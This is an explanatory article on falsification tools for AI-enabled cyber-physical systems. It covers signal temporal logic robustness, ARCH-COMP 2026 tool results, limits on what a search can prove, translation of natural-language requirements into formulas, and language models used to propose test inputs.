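# Are falsification tools for AI-enabled cyber-physical systems fully automated, accurate and scalable?

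## How falsification works and what it can show

Falsification is a way of testing cyber-physical systems, which use software to sense and control a physical process. Examples are a car with cruise control, an aircraft with automatic ground avoidance, and a pacemaker. An engineer states a requirement in a formal language, for instance that a car's speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. A tool then runs one simulation after another, searching for an input that makes the system break the requirement. Such an input, together with the behaviour it produces, is called a counterexample.

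Most of these tools date from work on controllers designed by hand. Neural networks now do part of the controllers' work, and researchers want tools that can handle AI-enabled systems, meaning cyber-physical systems in which a learned component does some of the control or perception. The stated goal of one US-funded project was to build a fully automated, accurate and scalable tool. How fully any tool can meet that goal depends on how the search works and what an engineer can conclude when it ends.

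### Plant and controller

A model of a cyber-physical system consists of a plant, which is the physical process, and a controller, which decides what command to send it. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes the loop between them with three signals, or quantities that vary over time: the plant's state, an external input and the controller's command. The controller reads the current state and the external input, and computes a command. The command and the current state determine the plant's next state, and the process repeats until the simulation ends. In adaptive cruise control, one of the paper's examples, the external input is the acceleration of the car in front. The command is the acceleration of the car behind, which should hold a chosen speed as long as the gap between them exceeds a safe distance.

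The traditional controller for this system uses model predictive control. At each step, it uses a linear model to predict both cars' motion over a short horizon, and optimises its acceleration command based on that prediction. Song and colleagues built a second version with a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning. During training, the network issues commands in simulation and receives a reward, which falls when the car breaches the safe distance and rises as the car nears its target speed. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward.

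An engineer can read the prediction model and the objective in a model predictive controller. In a trained network, the engineer can read only the weights, and the designers' intentions are expressed in the reward, which is much looser than a control law. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) point out in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that reinforcement learning also works without the explicit model of the system's dynamics that traditional control often requires.

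The swap changes the falsification procedure very little. The basic algorithm treats the plant and controller together as a black box, feeding in an external input and observing the output, so the same tool runs on either version. Experiments are needed to show whether it finds violations as readily in both.

### Scoring a requirement

Requirements are usually written in signal temporal logic (STL). Its simplest formulas, such as "120 − speed ≥ 0", compare a quantity with a threshold at one moment. Larger formulas combine smaller ones with "not" and "and", or apply them over a period of time. Writing "always[0,20]" before a formula means that it must hold at every moment of the next 20 seconds, while "eventually[0,20]" means that it must hold at least once in that time.

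A plain yes or no would give a search little to go on, since an input that takes the car to 119 and an input that leaves it parked would both get a "yes". STL therefore has a second, numerical reading, called robustness, which measures by how much a behaviour satisfies or violates a formula. Fainekos and Pappas defined such a measure for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, and Donzé and Maler defined one for STL itself, as *Stochastic Local Search* recounts. The standard definition, which Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, also use, builds the score of a formula from the scores of its parts. With ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of the formula φ at time t, the rules are these:

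| Formula | What it demands at time t | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | the quantity h is at least zero | h(t) |
| not φ | φ fails | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | both hold | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always[a,b] φ | φ holds at every moment from t+a to t+b | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | φ holds at some moment from t+a to t+b | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |

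Over continuous time, the minimum and maximum are strictly an infimum and a supremum, but this makes no difference in practice. A positive score means that the behaviour satisfies the requirement, and a negative score means that it violates it. The absolute value of the score is the margin of satisfaction or violation.

The scoring rules can be nested. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition of tools for testing and verifying systems with continuous dynamics, includes a model of five cars driving in a row. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists always[0,70] eventually[0,30] (gap ≥ 15) among the model's requirements, where "gap" is the gap between the fourth and fifth cars. To score a simulation, a program finds the largest value of "gap − 15" over the 30 seconds following each moment of the first 70 seconds. The score is the smallest of these maxima. It is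 negative exactly when the gap stays below 15 throughout at least one of these 30-second stretches.

The same rules give the robustness of a requirement of the form "if φ then ψ", which is equivalent to "not both φ and not-ψ". Its robustness is the larger of −ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t). For example, one ARCH-COMP requirement for a car with automatic transmission states that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds. To violate it, an input has to keep the engine below 3,000 for the full 30 seconds and still get the car to 35 within the first 4. An input that revs the engine past 3,000 in that time makes the "if" part false and so satisfies the requirement.

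### The search loop

With a number to minimise, looking for a counterexample becomes an optimisation problem. The loop runs as follows.

1. Someone chooses an input parameterisation. A signal over 50 seconds has a value at each of infinitely many moments, which no optimiser can handle, so a short list of numbers (the control points) and a rule for interpolating between them stand in for it.
2. The tool picks a first list of numbers within the allowed ranges, often at random.
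3. The simulator turns the list into an input signal, runs plant and controller together, and returns the output signals.
4. A monitoring program computes the robustness of the requirement on those outputs.
5. If the robustness is negative, the tool stops and reports the input as a counterexample. If not, the optimiser uses the scores so far to propose a new list, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. When the number of simulations reaches the budget, the tool stops and reports that it found no violation.

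To propose inputs in step 5, classic tools use what Song and colleagues call hill-climbing algorithms, which first sample inputs at random and then propose new ones to try to lower the score. Examples include simulated annealing and CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that keeps reshaping the distribution from which it draws candidates. These methods suit the problem because they need only scores, not derivatives, and robustness is generally neither smooth nor convex, owing to its nested minima and maxima and the complexity of the model. The search can reach an input where every small change raises the score, even though a violation lies elsewhere.

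Some tools put a surrogate between the optimiser and the simulator. ARIsTEO, a tool for models that take hours per simulation, fits a fast approximate model to a few real runs and searches that instead. It then checks any violation it finds on the original model. If the violation is spurious, ARIsTEO uses the new data to improve the approximation and searches again. The requirement and its score stay the same, but the search takes less time because the slow model runs less often.

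### A worked example

The automatic-transmission model is a standard test case, built in Simulink, a widely used environment for modelling control systems. The car starts at rest. The model has two inputs, a throttle between 0 and 100 and a brake between 0 and 325, and three outputs: vehicle speed, engine speed and gear. Its first requirement, AT1, is the one about speed:

always[0,20] (speed ≤ 120)

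According to the table above, the robustness is the minimum of "120 − speed" over the first 20 seconds, which equals 120 minus the highest speed in that window.

In the example, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, each set spread evenly over a 50-second simulation. Each candidate input is therefore a list of ten numbers, and the search space is a ten-dimensional box.

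The first input, (100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0), applies full throttle at the first three throttle points, none at the other four, and no braking. The throttle decreases gradually between the third point, at 16.7 seconds, and the fourth, at 25 seconds. The car reaches 119.6 at 20 seconds, so the robustness is about +0.4 and the input satisfies the requirement. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, but only after the requirement's time window has ended.

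If all seven throttle points are set to 100 and the brake stays at zero, the speed at second 20 is 120.2 and the robustness is about −0.2, so the search ends.

At full throttle with no braking, the car exceeds the limit by only a fifth of a unit. The violating inputs must therefore lie in a small corner of the input space, where the throttle stays near its maximum until second 20 and the brake stays near zero. A person who knows what a throttle does would try that corner first. An optimiser receives only ten unnamed numbers and a score, so it has to search for the corner, and a method that ignores the scores will seldom sample from it.

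### The rules of the common test

The falsification category of ARCH-COMP compares tools under mostly shared conditions. Each tool runs ten trials per requirement, because most of the algorithms involve chance, and each trial may use at most 1,500 simulations. Khandait and colleagues report the falsification rate, which is the number of trials out of ten in which the tool found a counterexample, and the mean and median number of simulations it needed. Participants run the experiments on their own computers and submit the violating inputs, which the lead organiser replays to check them. Because the computers differ, the competition compares simulation counts rather than running times.

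The mean and median number of simulations cover only successful trials, so they are misleading without the falsification rate. On one requirement for the five cars, under the fixed input format, the tool ATheNA succeeded in three trials out of ten and ARIsTEO in eight. ATheNA still looks about five times as efficient by the mean, because its successful trials needed 46.7 simulations on average, compared with 231.4 for ARIsTEO.

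In Instance 1 of the input format, participants choose their own parameterisation, as long as the signals are piecewise continuous and stay within range. The choice should be "reasonable", meaning under the rules that it follows from the problem's specification without using knowledge of the solution, and the participants agreed to judge this by common sense. In Instance 2, the format is fixed. For the automatic transmission, the inputs are piecewise constant and may change at most once every five seconds. The two formats can contain different violating inputs, or many in one and few in the other. For example, one requirement for the transmission forbids the car from leaving first gear within 2.5 seconds of entering it. Under Instance 1, uniform random sampling, which draws inputs evenly and without guidance, found a violation in one trial out of ten, using the parameterisation its operators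 had chosen. Under Instance 2, it found one in all ten trials, after about 20 simulations on average.

The 2026 edition had eight tools. Khandait and colleagues named no winner because no tool had a clear advantage over all the others. They also caution that the tools are hard to compare directly because they work in very different ways, and that some could not handle every requirement. Two of the benchmark models use a neural network as the controller: a magnet that should hover at a reference position, and a steam condenser that should hold its pressure. Most of the others use conventional control logic, so success across the whole benchmark set is only indirect evidence about AI-enabled systems.

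### What a counterexample proves, and what silence does not

AT1 is a statement about every admissible input, so one violating input refutes it. Anyone who has the model can easily check the refutation by replaying the input and looking at the speed. However, the refutation holds only for the model. If the simulation misrepresents the engine, the real car may stay under the limit, so an engineer still has to decide whether the flaw is in the controller or the simulation.

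A search that finds no violation does not prove that the system meets its requirement. The algorithm that Song and colleagues set out returns "Failure" in that case, which describes the tool rather than the system. AT1 can certainly be violated, yet in the 2026 competition uniform random sampling, ARIsTEO and ATheNA all failed to find a violation in any of their ten trials, under both input formats, with up to 1,500 simulations per trial. An engineer using any of the three could have run 15,000 simulations and wrongly concluded that the car obeys the limit. Under Instance 2, Ψ-TaLiRo, a toolbox that entered a form of Bayesian optimisation, found a violation in five of ten trials and needed 1,132 simulations on average when it did. GLLMPro, which asks a language model for candidate inputs, found one with its first simulation in all ten trials.

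Running more simulations without finding a violation would strengthen the evidence that none exists, but would not prove it. The tool tries finitely many points in a continuous space, and a violation may lie between them. The parameterisation also excludes most signals. With three brake points over 50 seconds, no candidate signal can include a half-second tap of the brake, so even an exhaustive search of the ten-dimensional box would leave that manoeuvre untested.

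No program can take any hybrid system and any requirement and always return the right answer. Hybrid systems mix continuous motion with jumps between discrete modes, as a car's speed mixes with its gears. Theorists study them as hybrid automata, which have a finite set of modes and, in each mode, a rule for how the continuous variables change. The basic question is whether an automaton can reach a given set of states. AT1, for example, asks whether the car can reach a speed above 120 within 20 seconds. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) proved in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* that no algorithm can answer the reachability question for every hybrid automaton. This is true even of timed automata, whose only continuous variables are steadily running clocks, once a single stopwatch that can pause is added.

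The proof reduces the halting problem for two-counter machines to reachability. Mitra explains this reduction in *Reachability analysis* for the closely related rectangular hybrid automata. A two-counter machine stores two whole numbers, which it can raise, lower and compare with zero, and these operations are enough to carry out any computation. The reduction encodes the counters in an automaton's continuous variables, so that the automaton reaches a certain state exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm for reachability could therefore decide whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which is impossible.

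This rules out a method that works for all models, but one may still exist for particular models or narrower classes. A time limit, such as the 20 seconds in AT1, helps in some cases. *On The Reachability Problem for Recursive Hybrid Automata* (2014) lists several problems that become decidable with such a limit, but also proves that reachability stays undecidable for recursive timed automata with five or more clocks. In *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) instead assume that signals change only at fixed ticks. Under that assumption, an STL formula and its tick-by-tick counterpart always agree, and a standard model checker can verify the counterpart. They applied the method to a model of the heart's electrical conduction with 33 nodes.

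Proofs of this kind depend on their assumptions and on a description of the system that a checker can analyse. Falsification requires only an executable simulator, so engineers can apply it to large industrial models and to neural controllers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe this trade-off as "wider applicability at the cost of less rigorous guarantees".

### Three claims for a planned tool

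Khouloud Gaaloul's FAICYS project at the University of Michigan-Dearborn combines the claims of automation, accuracy and scalability. The US National Science Foundation authorised $175,000 for it, according to the university's *Office of Research update for May 2024* (2024), and the award ran from March 2024 to February 2026. Gaaloul's public abstract for the award, *Model-Based Verification for AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes two phases. The first collects and classifies models of AI-enabled systems and measures how well existing falsification methods work on them. The second develops a new method intended to find severe violations with fewer simulation runs. Stochastic optimisation identifies the regions of the input space most prone to violations, and a reinforcement learning agent searches those regions for the most critical violations.

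Gaaloul's 2025 poster for the project lists three features of the framework, "Fully Automated", "Accurate Detection" and "Efficient & Scalable", but does not define or measure any of them. Full automation concerns who makes the choices around the loop, such as the control points, the ranges and the optimiser's settings. Accuracy can fail through a false alarm, when a reported counterexample does not violate the requirement, or through a missed violation, when a trial reports nothing although a violating input exists in the space it searched. Replaying the counterexample exposes a false alarm, but a missed violation can be counted only if someone knows of the violating input by other means. Scalability concerns how the number of simulations and their computing time grow as the system becomes larger and as engineers retrain and retest the controller.

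Full automation, accuracy and scalability are aims for FAICYS. The university's notice states that the project "plans to design" its approach, and the award abstract mentions the "potential to develop an open-source falsification tool". The poster gives a 20–30% cut in safety-critical failure rates as an expected impact. The accomplishments it lists are structural comparisons of AI-driven and traditional models, and fault-detection results. In their published experiments, Yusuf and Gaaloul ran S-TaLiRo, a falsification tool that long predates the project, so those results measure the problem FAICYS is meant to solve and do not show how well FAICYS itself performs.

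## What full automation would require

Developers who call a falsification tool "fully automated" may mean one of three things. The weakest is unattended search, in which someone sets the tool up and it then proposes inputs, runs simulations and stops without help. Untuned use is stronger, because the tool must also work with its default settings on a model that is new to its developers. The strongest is end-to-end automation, in which the tool goes from a requirement in ordinary language to a diagnosed fault without human help.

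All eight tools in the 2026 ARCH-COMP report search for counterexamples without human intervention. They differ in how much their developers tuned them for each model, and none of them automates the whole process.

### Who does each job today

Seven jobs surround the search. The table shows who does each of them in the competition and what programs contribute.

| Job | Who does it | What programs contribute |
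|---|---|---|
| Build the model | Engineers and benchmark designers | They simulate it |
| Write the requirement | Benchmark designers, in temporal logic | Language models can draft formulas, with errors |
| Set the input ranges | Benchmark designers | They reject inputs outside the ranges |
| Choose the parameterisation | Each team under Instance 1, the organisers under Instance 2 | They interpolate between control points |
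| Choose the search settings | Each tool's developers, in some cases separately for every requirement | They can read a few settings off the formula |
| Check the counterexample | The lead organiser | They replay the input and recompute the verdict |
| Diagnose the fault | Nobody in the competition, engineers in practice | Some tools point to suspicious inputs or moments |

The choice of input ranges determines which failures a tool can find. In the transmission model, the designers allow throttle and brake at the same time, so a tool may report a counterexample in which the driver presses both pedals to the floor. In the steam condenser model, they restrict the input to between 3.99 and 4.01, so tools will miss any failure that occurs if the real input drifts to 4.05.

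The parameterisation similarly restricts the search. A three-point signal, for example, cannot contain a half-second tap of the brake. *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramezani, 2022) treats the choice of parameterisation as a research problem of its own and compares the options by how well they cover the input space and the time and frequency domains.

The competition does not require an explanation of why the controller failed. Two tools partly help with this diagnosis. CRLFal, which trains a reinforcement learning agent to produce inputs, estimates how much the system's behaviour at each step contributes to a violation. FlexiFal fits a decision tree to its simulations and extracts the input conditions associated with low scores. An engineer still has to find the mistake in the control logic or, if the controller is a neural network, decide what to change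 in its training.

### The settings behind the 2026 results

Khandait and colleagues describe how each team configured its tool. The clearest case of hand guidance is ATheNA, a Matlab toolbox that adds a second score to robustness. An engineer writes this second score, called a manual fitness function, to reward inputs that look promising. The optimiser then minimises a weighted average:

w × automatic score + (1 − w) × manual score

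The automatic score comes from the formula in the usual way. The team wrote the manual functions by "reverse-engineering the model", and set each weight w according to its confidence in the two scores. For AT1, the 120 speed limit, w is 0.4, and the manual function rewards a high throttle over the first 17 seconds and light braking over the first 25. For two gear-change requirements w is zero, so the automatic score does not guide the search. The team wrote 25 different manual functions to cover 29 requirements.

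ATheNA searches unattended, but only after a person has studied the model. The manual fitness function for AT1 nearly describes a falsifying input. The competition's rule on "reasonable" parameterisations doesn't cover fitness functions, but if it did, this one would come close to breaking it.

The guidance helped less than one might expect. Under Instance 1, uniform random sampling succeeded in all ten trials on 11 of the 17 requirements for the transmission, five-car and pacemaker models. It beat ATheNA on ten of those 11, with either more successes or fewer simulations. On AT2, a limit on engine speed, random sampling needed 7.6 simulations on average and ATheNA needed 179.2. On the other six requirements, where random sampling failed at least once, ATheNA had more successes on four and fewer on one. On the remaining one, AT1, both failed in every trial, even though ATheNA's function pointed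 towards the right corner of the input space. The comparison is rough, because ATheNA and random sampling may have used different parameterisations.

The pacemaker example shows how much a good hint can help the search. The device must, among other things, count at least eight paces within ten seconds. The input is the lowest heart rate the device should allow, between 50 and 90 beats per minute. At 50 beats per minute, ten seconds contain barely more than eight beats, so low settings are the obvious place to look. ATheNA's manual function steers the search towards them, and the tool succeeded in all ten trials, after about 130 simulations on average. Random sampling succeeded in eight of ten, after about 572.

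A hint can easily fail, as one requirement for the five cars shows. The requirement is that every gap between neighbouring cars stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds. ATheNA's function rewards a high throttle at the start and a low throttle at second 17. With this function, the tool succeeded in ten trials under Instance 1, compared with seven for random sampling, but in only three under Instance 2, compared with six. Instance 2's fixed format has a control point only every five seconds, and so none at second 17, which may partly explain the weaker result.

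FalCAuN learns an automaton from simulations and checks the requirement on it. To do this, it needs a time step between control points and a short list of permitted input values. For the transmission, the developer chose steps of two seconds, throttle values of 0, 50 and 100, and brake values of 0 and 325. This choice matters a great deal. The list includes full throttle with no braking, and FalCAuN reported a violation of AT1 in all ten trials, after 448 simulations.

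A program could choose most of FalCAuN's settings. The developer used the shortest time step that kept the encoded requirement small enough for the model checker, and took the output thresholds from the constants in the formula. The input values for all four models are evenly spaced and include both ends of the range, so only their number has to be chosen. FalCAuN as entered needs tuning, but little extra work could remove that need.

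FlexiFal is further from working without tuning. Its team chose the size of the initial data set and the number of random simulations by trial and error, trying to keep both small "while ensuring successful falsification". An engineer with a new model cannot follow that rule, because nobody yet knows whether a violation exists. The results also suggest that the reported number of simulations partly reflects the chosen size of the initial data set. On two requirements for the five cars, FlexiFal's mean and median are both exactly 280 simulations for one and 450 for the other, as one would expect if the tool usually succeeded as soon as it had collected a data set of the chosen size. Random sampling needed about 20 and 37 simulations on the same two requirements.

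Of the four tools discussed so far, ForeSee needs the least tuning. It searches over the parts of the formula as well as over inputs, and its developers used one default for the balance between exploring and exploiting and one for the effort spent on each attempt. They offer only one optimiser, CMA-ES, because in their experience it outperforms the others. Someone still has to choose the number of control points under Instance 1. With these defaults, ForeSee found inputs that violated AT1 in eight of ten trials.

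CRLFal's team also lists a single network design and a single set of learning settings, with a limit of 100 simulations per trial. CRLFal found a violation of AT1 in all ten trials after about 31 simulations, so a tool can do well on a hard requirement without being tuned for each one. But Khandait and colleagues report that some tools need tuning for each experiment, which "can be very time-consuming". This is one reason they accept partial entries.

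### A test for untuned use

Default settings can still owe their success to the benchmark. The models are public, and they did not change between the 2025 and 2026 editions. Developers may have settled on a default after seeing it succeed on these very models. A fair test would need three rules:

1. Developers freeze the tool before they see the test models. The tool may contain rules that compute settings from the formula and the input ranges.
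2. The organisers supply new models, each with a formula and input ranges, and run the tool themselves.
3. Every simulation that the tool uses to choose its settings counts towards the budget of 1,500.

The third rule would change some results. For example, if FlexiFal's developers had tried data sets of 70 and 140 simulations before they settled on 280, the full total would be 490 simulations, although the table lists 280. A program could do the same trial and error, and the tool would then count as automated, with all 490 simulations included in its total.

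The developers must also freeze the tool in advance, because a count of simulations leaves out the hours a person spends reading a model. ATheNA could enter only with a program that writes the functions people now write by hand. ForeSee could enter almost unchanged, and so could FalCAuN if it had a rule for spacing its input values.

FalBenchGen, a program that automatically generated five of the competition's current models, could generate more after the tools are frozen. These models are trained on artificial signals, however, so success on them may not carry over to a real engine. Industrial models would be more convincing, but companies rarely publish them. A carmaker could run the frozen tools on its own models and publish only the scores.

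### Turning a sentence into a formula

End-to-end automation has to start earlier, with the requirement itself. Lidén Eddeland (2022), in *On Falsification of Large-Scale Cyber-Physical Systems*, a thesis written with Volvo Cars, reports that engineers in industry typically lack the expertise to write correct specifications in formal logic. His solution is a program that converts specifications built in Simulink, which the engineers already use, into temporal logic. This works when the engineer has already made the requirement precise, but most requirements begin as sentences in natural language. A March 2026 meeting report by Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, still lists constructing formal specifications as an open problem in the field.

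The competition's requirement AT6a shows why the step is difficult. An engineer might express it as "if engine speed stays below 3,000, then speed stays below 35". The translator has to supply the missing time limits and decide whether the two conditions apply to the same moments. The table compares the competition's formula with two plausible mistranslations.

| Formula | Difference | What a search would find |
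|---|---|---|
| (always[0,30] engine < 3,000) implies (always[0,4] speed < 35) | None: this is AT6a | Inputs that keep the engine below 3,000 for 30 seconds and still get the car to 35 within 4 |
| (always[0,30] engine < 3,000) implies (eventually[0,4] speed < 35) | "Eventually" replaces the second "always" | Nothing, however long it runs |
| always[0,4] (engine < 3,000 implies speed < 35) | One "always" covers the whole implication | All violations of AT6a, and others besides |

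No simulation can violate the formula in the second row, because "eventually" only requires the speed to be below 35 at some moment, and the car starts at rest. The formula is grammatical and uses the right signals and numbers. A tool could run 15,000 simulations on it and report no violation, just as it might for a car that meets the intended requirement. The only clue would be that the scores could never fall below 35.

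Too many inputs violate the formula in the third row. If an input violates AT6a, it can be changed so that the driver presses the throttle to the floor from second 10. The first four seconds stay the same, so the new input still violates the third formula. But engine speed now passes 3,000 rpm later in the run, so AT6a holds. Replaying the input would not reveal the mistake, because a replay checks the behaviour against the formula, not against what the engineer meant. The engineer may even prefer the third formula after seeing this example, but deciding requires knowing what the requirement is for.

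### Requirements that hold vacuously

Even when the formula is correct, any input that revs the engine to 3,000 rpm satisfies AT6a regardless of the car's speed, because it makes the "if" part false. Logicians say that the requirement then holds vacuously.

The robustness score hides this problem. Suppose the engine peaks at 4,500 and the car reaches 40 within four seconds. The implication's score is the larger of 4,500 − 3,000 = 1,500 and 35 − 40 = −5, so it is +1,500. This looks like a comfortable pass, although the car broke the speed limit in the second half of the requirement.

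The same thing happens with any requirement to respond to an event. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) gives the standard example, a rule that every request must eventually lead to a grant. A run without requests satisfies the rule but doesn't show whether a request would have led to a grant.

A program can detect vacuous passes. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a check that builds a second formula, which is true when the "if" part never happens. Any behaviour that satisfies this formula is vacuous. For AT6a, the formula is "the engine reaches 3,000 at some moment in the 30 seconds". A tool could evaluate it on every simulation and report how many runs tested the car's speed.

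Many runs of the competition's transmission model do test AT6a, since random sampling violates it in all ten trials. But if engineers replaced the gear logic with a trained network that took the engine past 3,000 rpm on every input, AT6a would always hold without testing anything. The new controller would then appear safer than the old one.

### How accurately programs translate

Researchers have built large sets of sentences paired with STL formulas to train and test translators. *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 16,000 pairs. Six experts wrote the first 120, GPT-4 generated more from selected examples, and seven trained annotators spent two months checking the results. Their translator drafts a formula with a small fine-tuned model, retrieves the five most similar pairs and has GPT-4 revise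 the draft. The translator scored 55.9% on a measure of strict agreement with the reference formula, compared with 47.3% for GPT-4 alone.

One of the paper's own examples shows how much a translator may have to guess. In the automatic transmission example, whenever the speed is above 50, engine speed "should be below 3000 in three time units". The accompanying formula requires engine speed to be below 3,000 at some moment between one and three time units later, though the sentence doesn't mention a minimum of one unit. Other readers might choose a window from zero to three, or require engine speed to be below 3,000 exactly three units later.

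Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, assembled 28,880 requirements in English and Chinese, each paired with a formula. Nearly three quarters involve a calculation, such as converting feet to metres or half an hour to seconds. Their translator is a small model that uses ordinary programs for these calculations. It matched the reference formula in 51% of English cases, compared with 26% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 22% for GPT-5.4.

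Strict matching was unfair to the larger models. When people checked 100 English cases for meaning, Claude Opus 4.7 and the specialised translator both got 53 right. Strict matching also rejects harmless differences, such as a signal called "rotational_speed" where the reference has "rpm". That sort of error is easy to catch, because a monitoring program that cannot find the signal will stop. Other errors produce a formula that runs. Ye and colleagues examined 75 wrong answers from GPT-5.4, some of which contained several errors:

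- In 40%, the model added an event that the sentence did not call for. It turned a current that "surges past" 75 amperes into the moment of crossing 75, when the requirement applied whenever the current was above it.
- In about 35%, it made a mistake with a number or a unit.
- In about 35%, it used an ambiguous signal name.

The specialised translator also mistranslated a requirement in a way that can make part of it vacuous. An antenna's pitch had to stay under 1.2 degrees during a 120-second manoeuvre and, whenever it exceeded 0.8, fall below 0.5 within 15 seconds. The translator placed the recovery rule outside the "always" operator, so it applied only at the start. If the pitch starts below 0.8, the rule holds vacuously, and a search will never test whether the antenna recovers.

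Even the reference formulas contain errors. For a robot arm that had to stay within 5 centimetres of a target, one reference formula allowed only 5 millimetres in each direction. Ye and colleagues found this error by hand and say they did not check every pair.

The best results so far come from having the user check the translation in plain language. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) describes a loop in which one program translates the requirement into STL and another translates the formula back into a sentence. The second program receives only the formula, so it cannot silently correct a mistake. The user reads the sentence and accepts it or explains what is wrong. In one example, the user wrote that a projector blind must stay closed for the next five minutes, but the restatement said it would be closed "at some point" in that time. This exposed the same confusion of "always"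 and "eventually" as in the second row of the AT6a table, and one correction fixed it.

Ye and Yin tested seven models on 500 requirements written by experts. The best model translated 89% of them correctly on its first attempt. With feedback, the four strongest models reached 98.0% to 99.2%. The requirements, models and scoring all differ from those in *ReasonSTL*, so the rise in first-attempt scores from about 50% to 89% within a few months does not measure how much translation improved.

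The figures with feedback should also be read with caution. They count formulas that an automated judge accepted, although experts confirmed 629 of 634 accepted formulas. A simulated user supplied the corrections, but when a requirement was incomplete, the researchers gave that user a version completed by an expert, so the missing information still came from a person. The strongest model reached 99.5% when told why its formula was wrong, but 89.9% on the same cases when told only that it was wrong.

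In a separate trial with real users, the four strongest models produced a formula that the user accepted in 154 of 160 sessions. Acceptance is reliable only if the user reads carefully. In another experiment, Ye and Yin made the judge accept wrong formulas 10% of the time. For one mid-sized model, the share of formulas accepted rose to 92%, while the share that were correct fell from 76% to 62.5%.

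Other researchers limit what a translator can produce or when it can return a translation. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) notes that template-based systems guarantee correct translations of requirements that fit a template, but cannot express the rest. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) use a classifier that picks each part of a formula from a fixed set of options. Their system uses linear temporal logic, which is simpler than STL and has no real-valued signals. Every formula it produces is grammatical but, as they point out, may not mean what the user intended. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a system that withholds a translation when the restated formula differs too much from the original sentence. This prevents some errors, but someone then has to write the withheld formulas.

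### The case for keeping a person involved

One argument for human guidance comes from the pacemaker, where a simple observation about heart rates cut the average number of simulations by more than three quarters. Ramezani argues similarly for a search method that accepts prior knowledge about where violations are likely. A person who knows the system can also judge whether a counterexample matters. For example, a driver who presses both pedals to the floor for 30 seconds may break a requirement without revealing anything an engineer would want to fix.

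However, hand-written guidance rarely carries over to the next model. ATheNA's team needed 25 hand-written functions for 29 requirements, and one of them stopped helping when only the input format changed. The work also grows with the product. Lidén Eddeland reports that the downloadable software in a Volvo car grew from 1.5 megabytes in a 1998 model to 15 gigabytes in a 2020 model, and argues that relying too much on manual testing will not scale.

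Some knowledge can be reused across models or controllers. Ramezani's line-search method tries extreme input values early because they often break requirements in practice. Developers can build that rule into a tool once and use it on every model. Knowledge of the plant can also stay useful when the controller changes. For example, a low rate setting means fewer paces whichever controller runs the pacemaker. But a hint that depends on how one controller switches modes may be useless after retraining.

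Deciding what a requirement means differs from guiding the search. An engineer has to settle the time limits in AT6a only once, and can then reuse the formula for every later version of the controller. A mistake in the formula also lasts longer, because every later test repeats it. Ye and colleagues therefore describe their translator as a drafting assistant and recommend that domain experts review each formula before anyone uses it on a safety-critical system.

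## Language models that choose the test inputs

ATheNA's developers had to study each model before they could guide the optimiser's search. Much of the guidance they wrote was common knowledge, such as the fact that a car goes faster with more throttle and less brake. A large language model has learned such facts from its training text, so it might provide this guidance without an engineer. Two tools from 2026, LLM-Falsifier and GLLMPro, try this by using a language model to choose the next input, and leave the rest of the search loop unchanged.

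### How LLM-Falsifier works

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built LLM-Falsifier on top of Ψ-TaLiRo by replacing that tool's optimiser with a language model. The loop runs as follows for AT1, which sets a speed limit of 120.

1. A parser reads the Simulink files and extracts the names and ranges of the inputs, throttle and brake. It takes the name of the output, speed, from the formula.
2. A program writes a prompt with the formula, the names and one line for each of the ten control-point values. The first line, for example, describes the throttle level at second 0, between 0 and 100.
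3. The language model replies with ten numbers.
4. The simulator and the monitor score the input in the usual way.
5. If it is not a counterexample, the program adds the attempt to the prompt and asks for another. Each entry lists the input, its score, the speed at the control-point times, and the moment that determined the score, called the critical time.

LLM-Falsifier's prompt keeps the ten most recent attempts in order. OPRO, an earlier method that also uses a language model as an optimiser, generates several candidates at once and then gives the model only the best so far. LLM-Falsifier generates one at a time because each candidate requires a simulation. It needs no starting data, so the model generates the first input from the prompt alone.

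The simulator and the monitor, not the language model, determine whether an input violates the requirement, so a bad suggestion from the model wastes a simulation but does not create a false alarm. The researchers at a meeting organised by Zheng and colleagues favoured this arrangement and saw useful roles for language models in testing as "constrained components rather than trusted oracles".

LLM-Falsifier needs almost no tuning. The only settings that change between benchmarks are the control points, which it inherits from Ψ-TaLiRo. The only other manual step was typing in the input names for one aircraft model, because the model is written in Python, which the parser cannot read.

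### Critical time

The robustness of a temporal formula is a minimum or maximum over time, so it usually comes from a single moment. In the near miss described earlier, where the car reached 119.6, that moment came at 20 seconds. The speeds at the control-point times would not show this, because the nearest throttle points are at 16.7 and 25 seconds.

Nested formulas need more care. In always[0,10] eventually[1,3] (x ≥ 0), the inner part gives, for each moment, the highest value of x from one to three seconds later. The outer part then takes the lowest of these highs. Suppose the lowest belongs to second 2, which covers seconds 3 to 5, and x is highest at second 3. The critical time is then second 3, because the score is the value of x at that moment. In the example that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues plot, a slightly lower x at second 3 reduces the score from 0.6 to 0.54.

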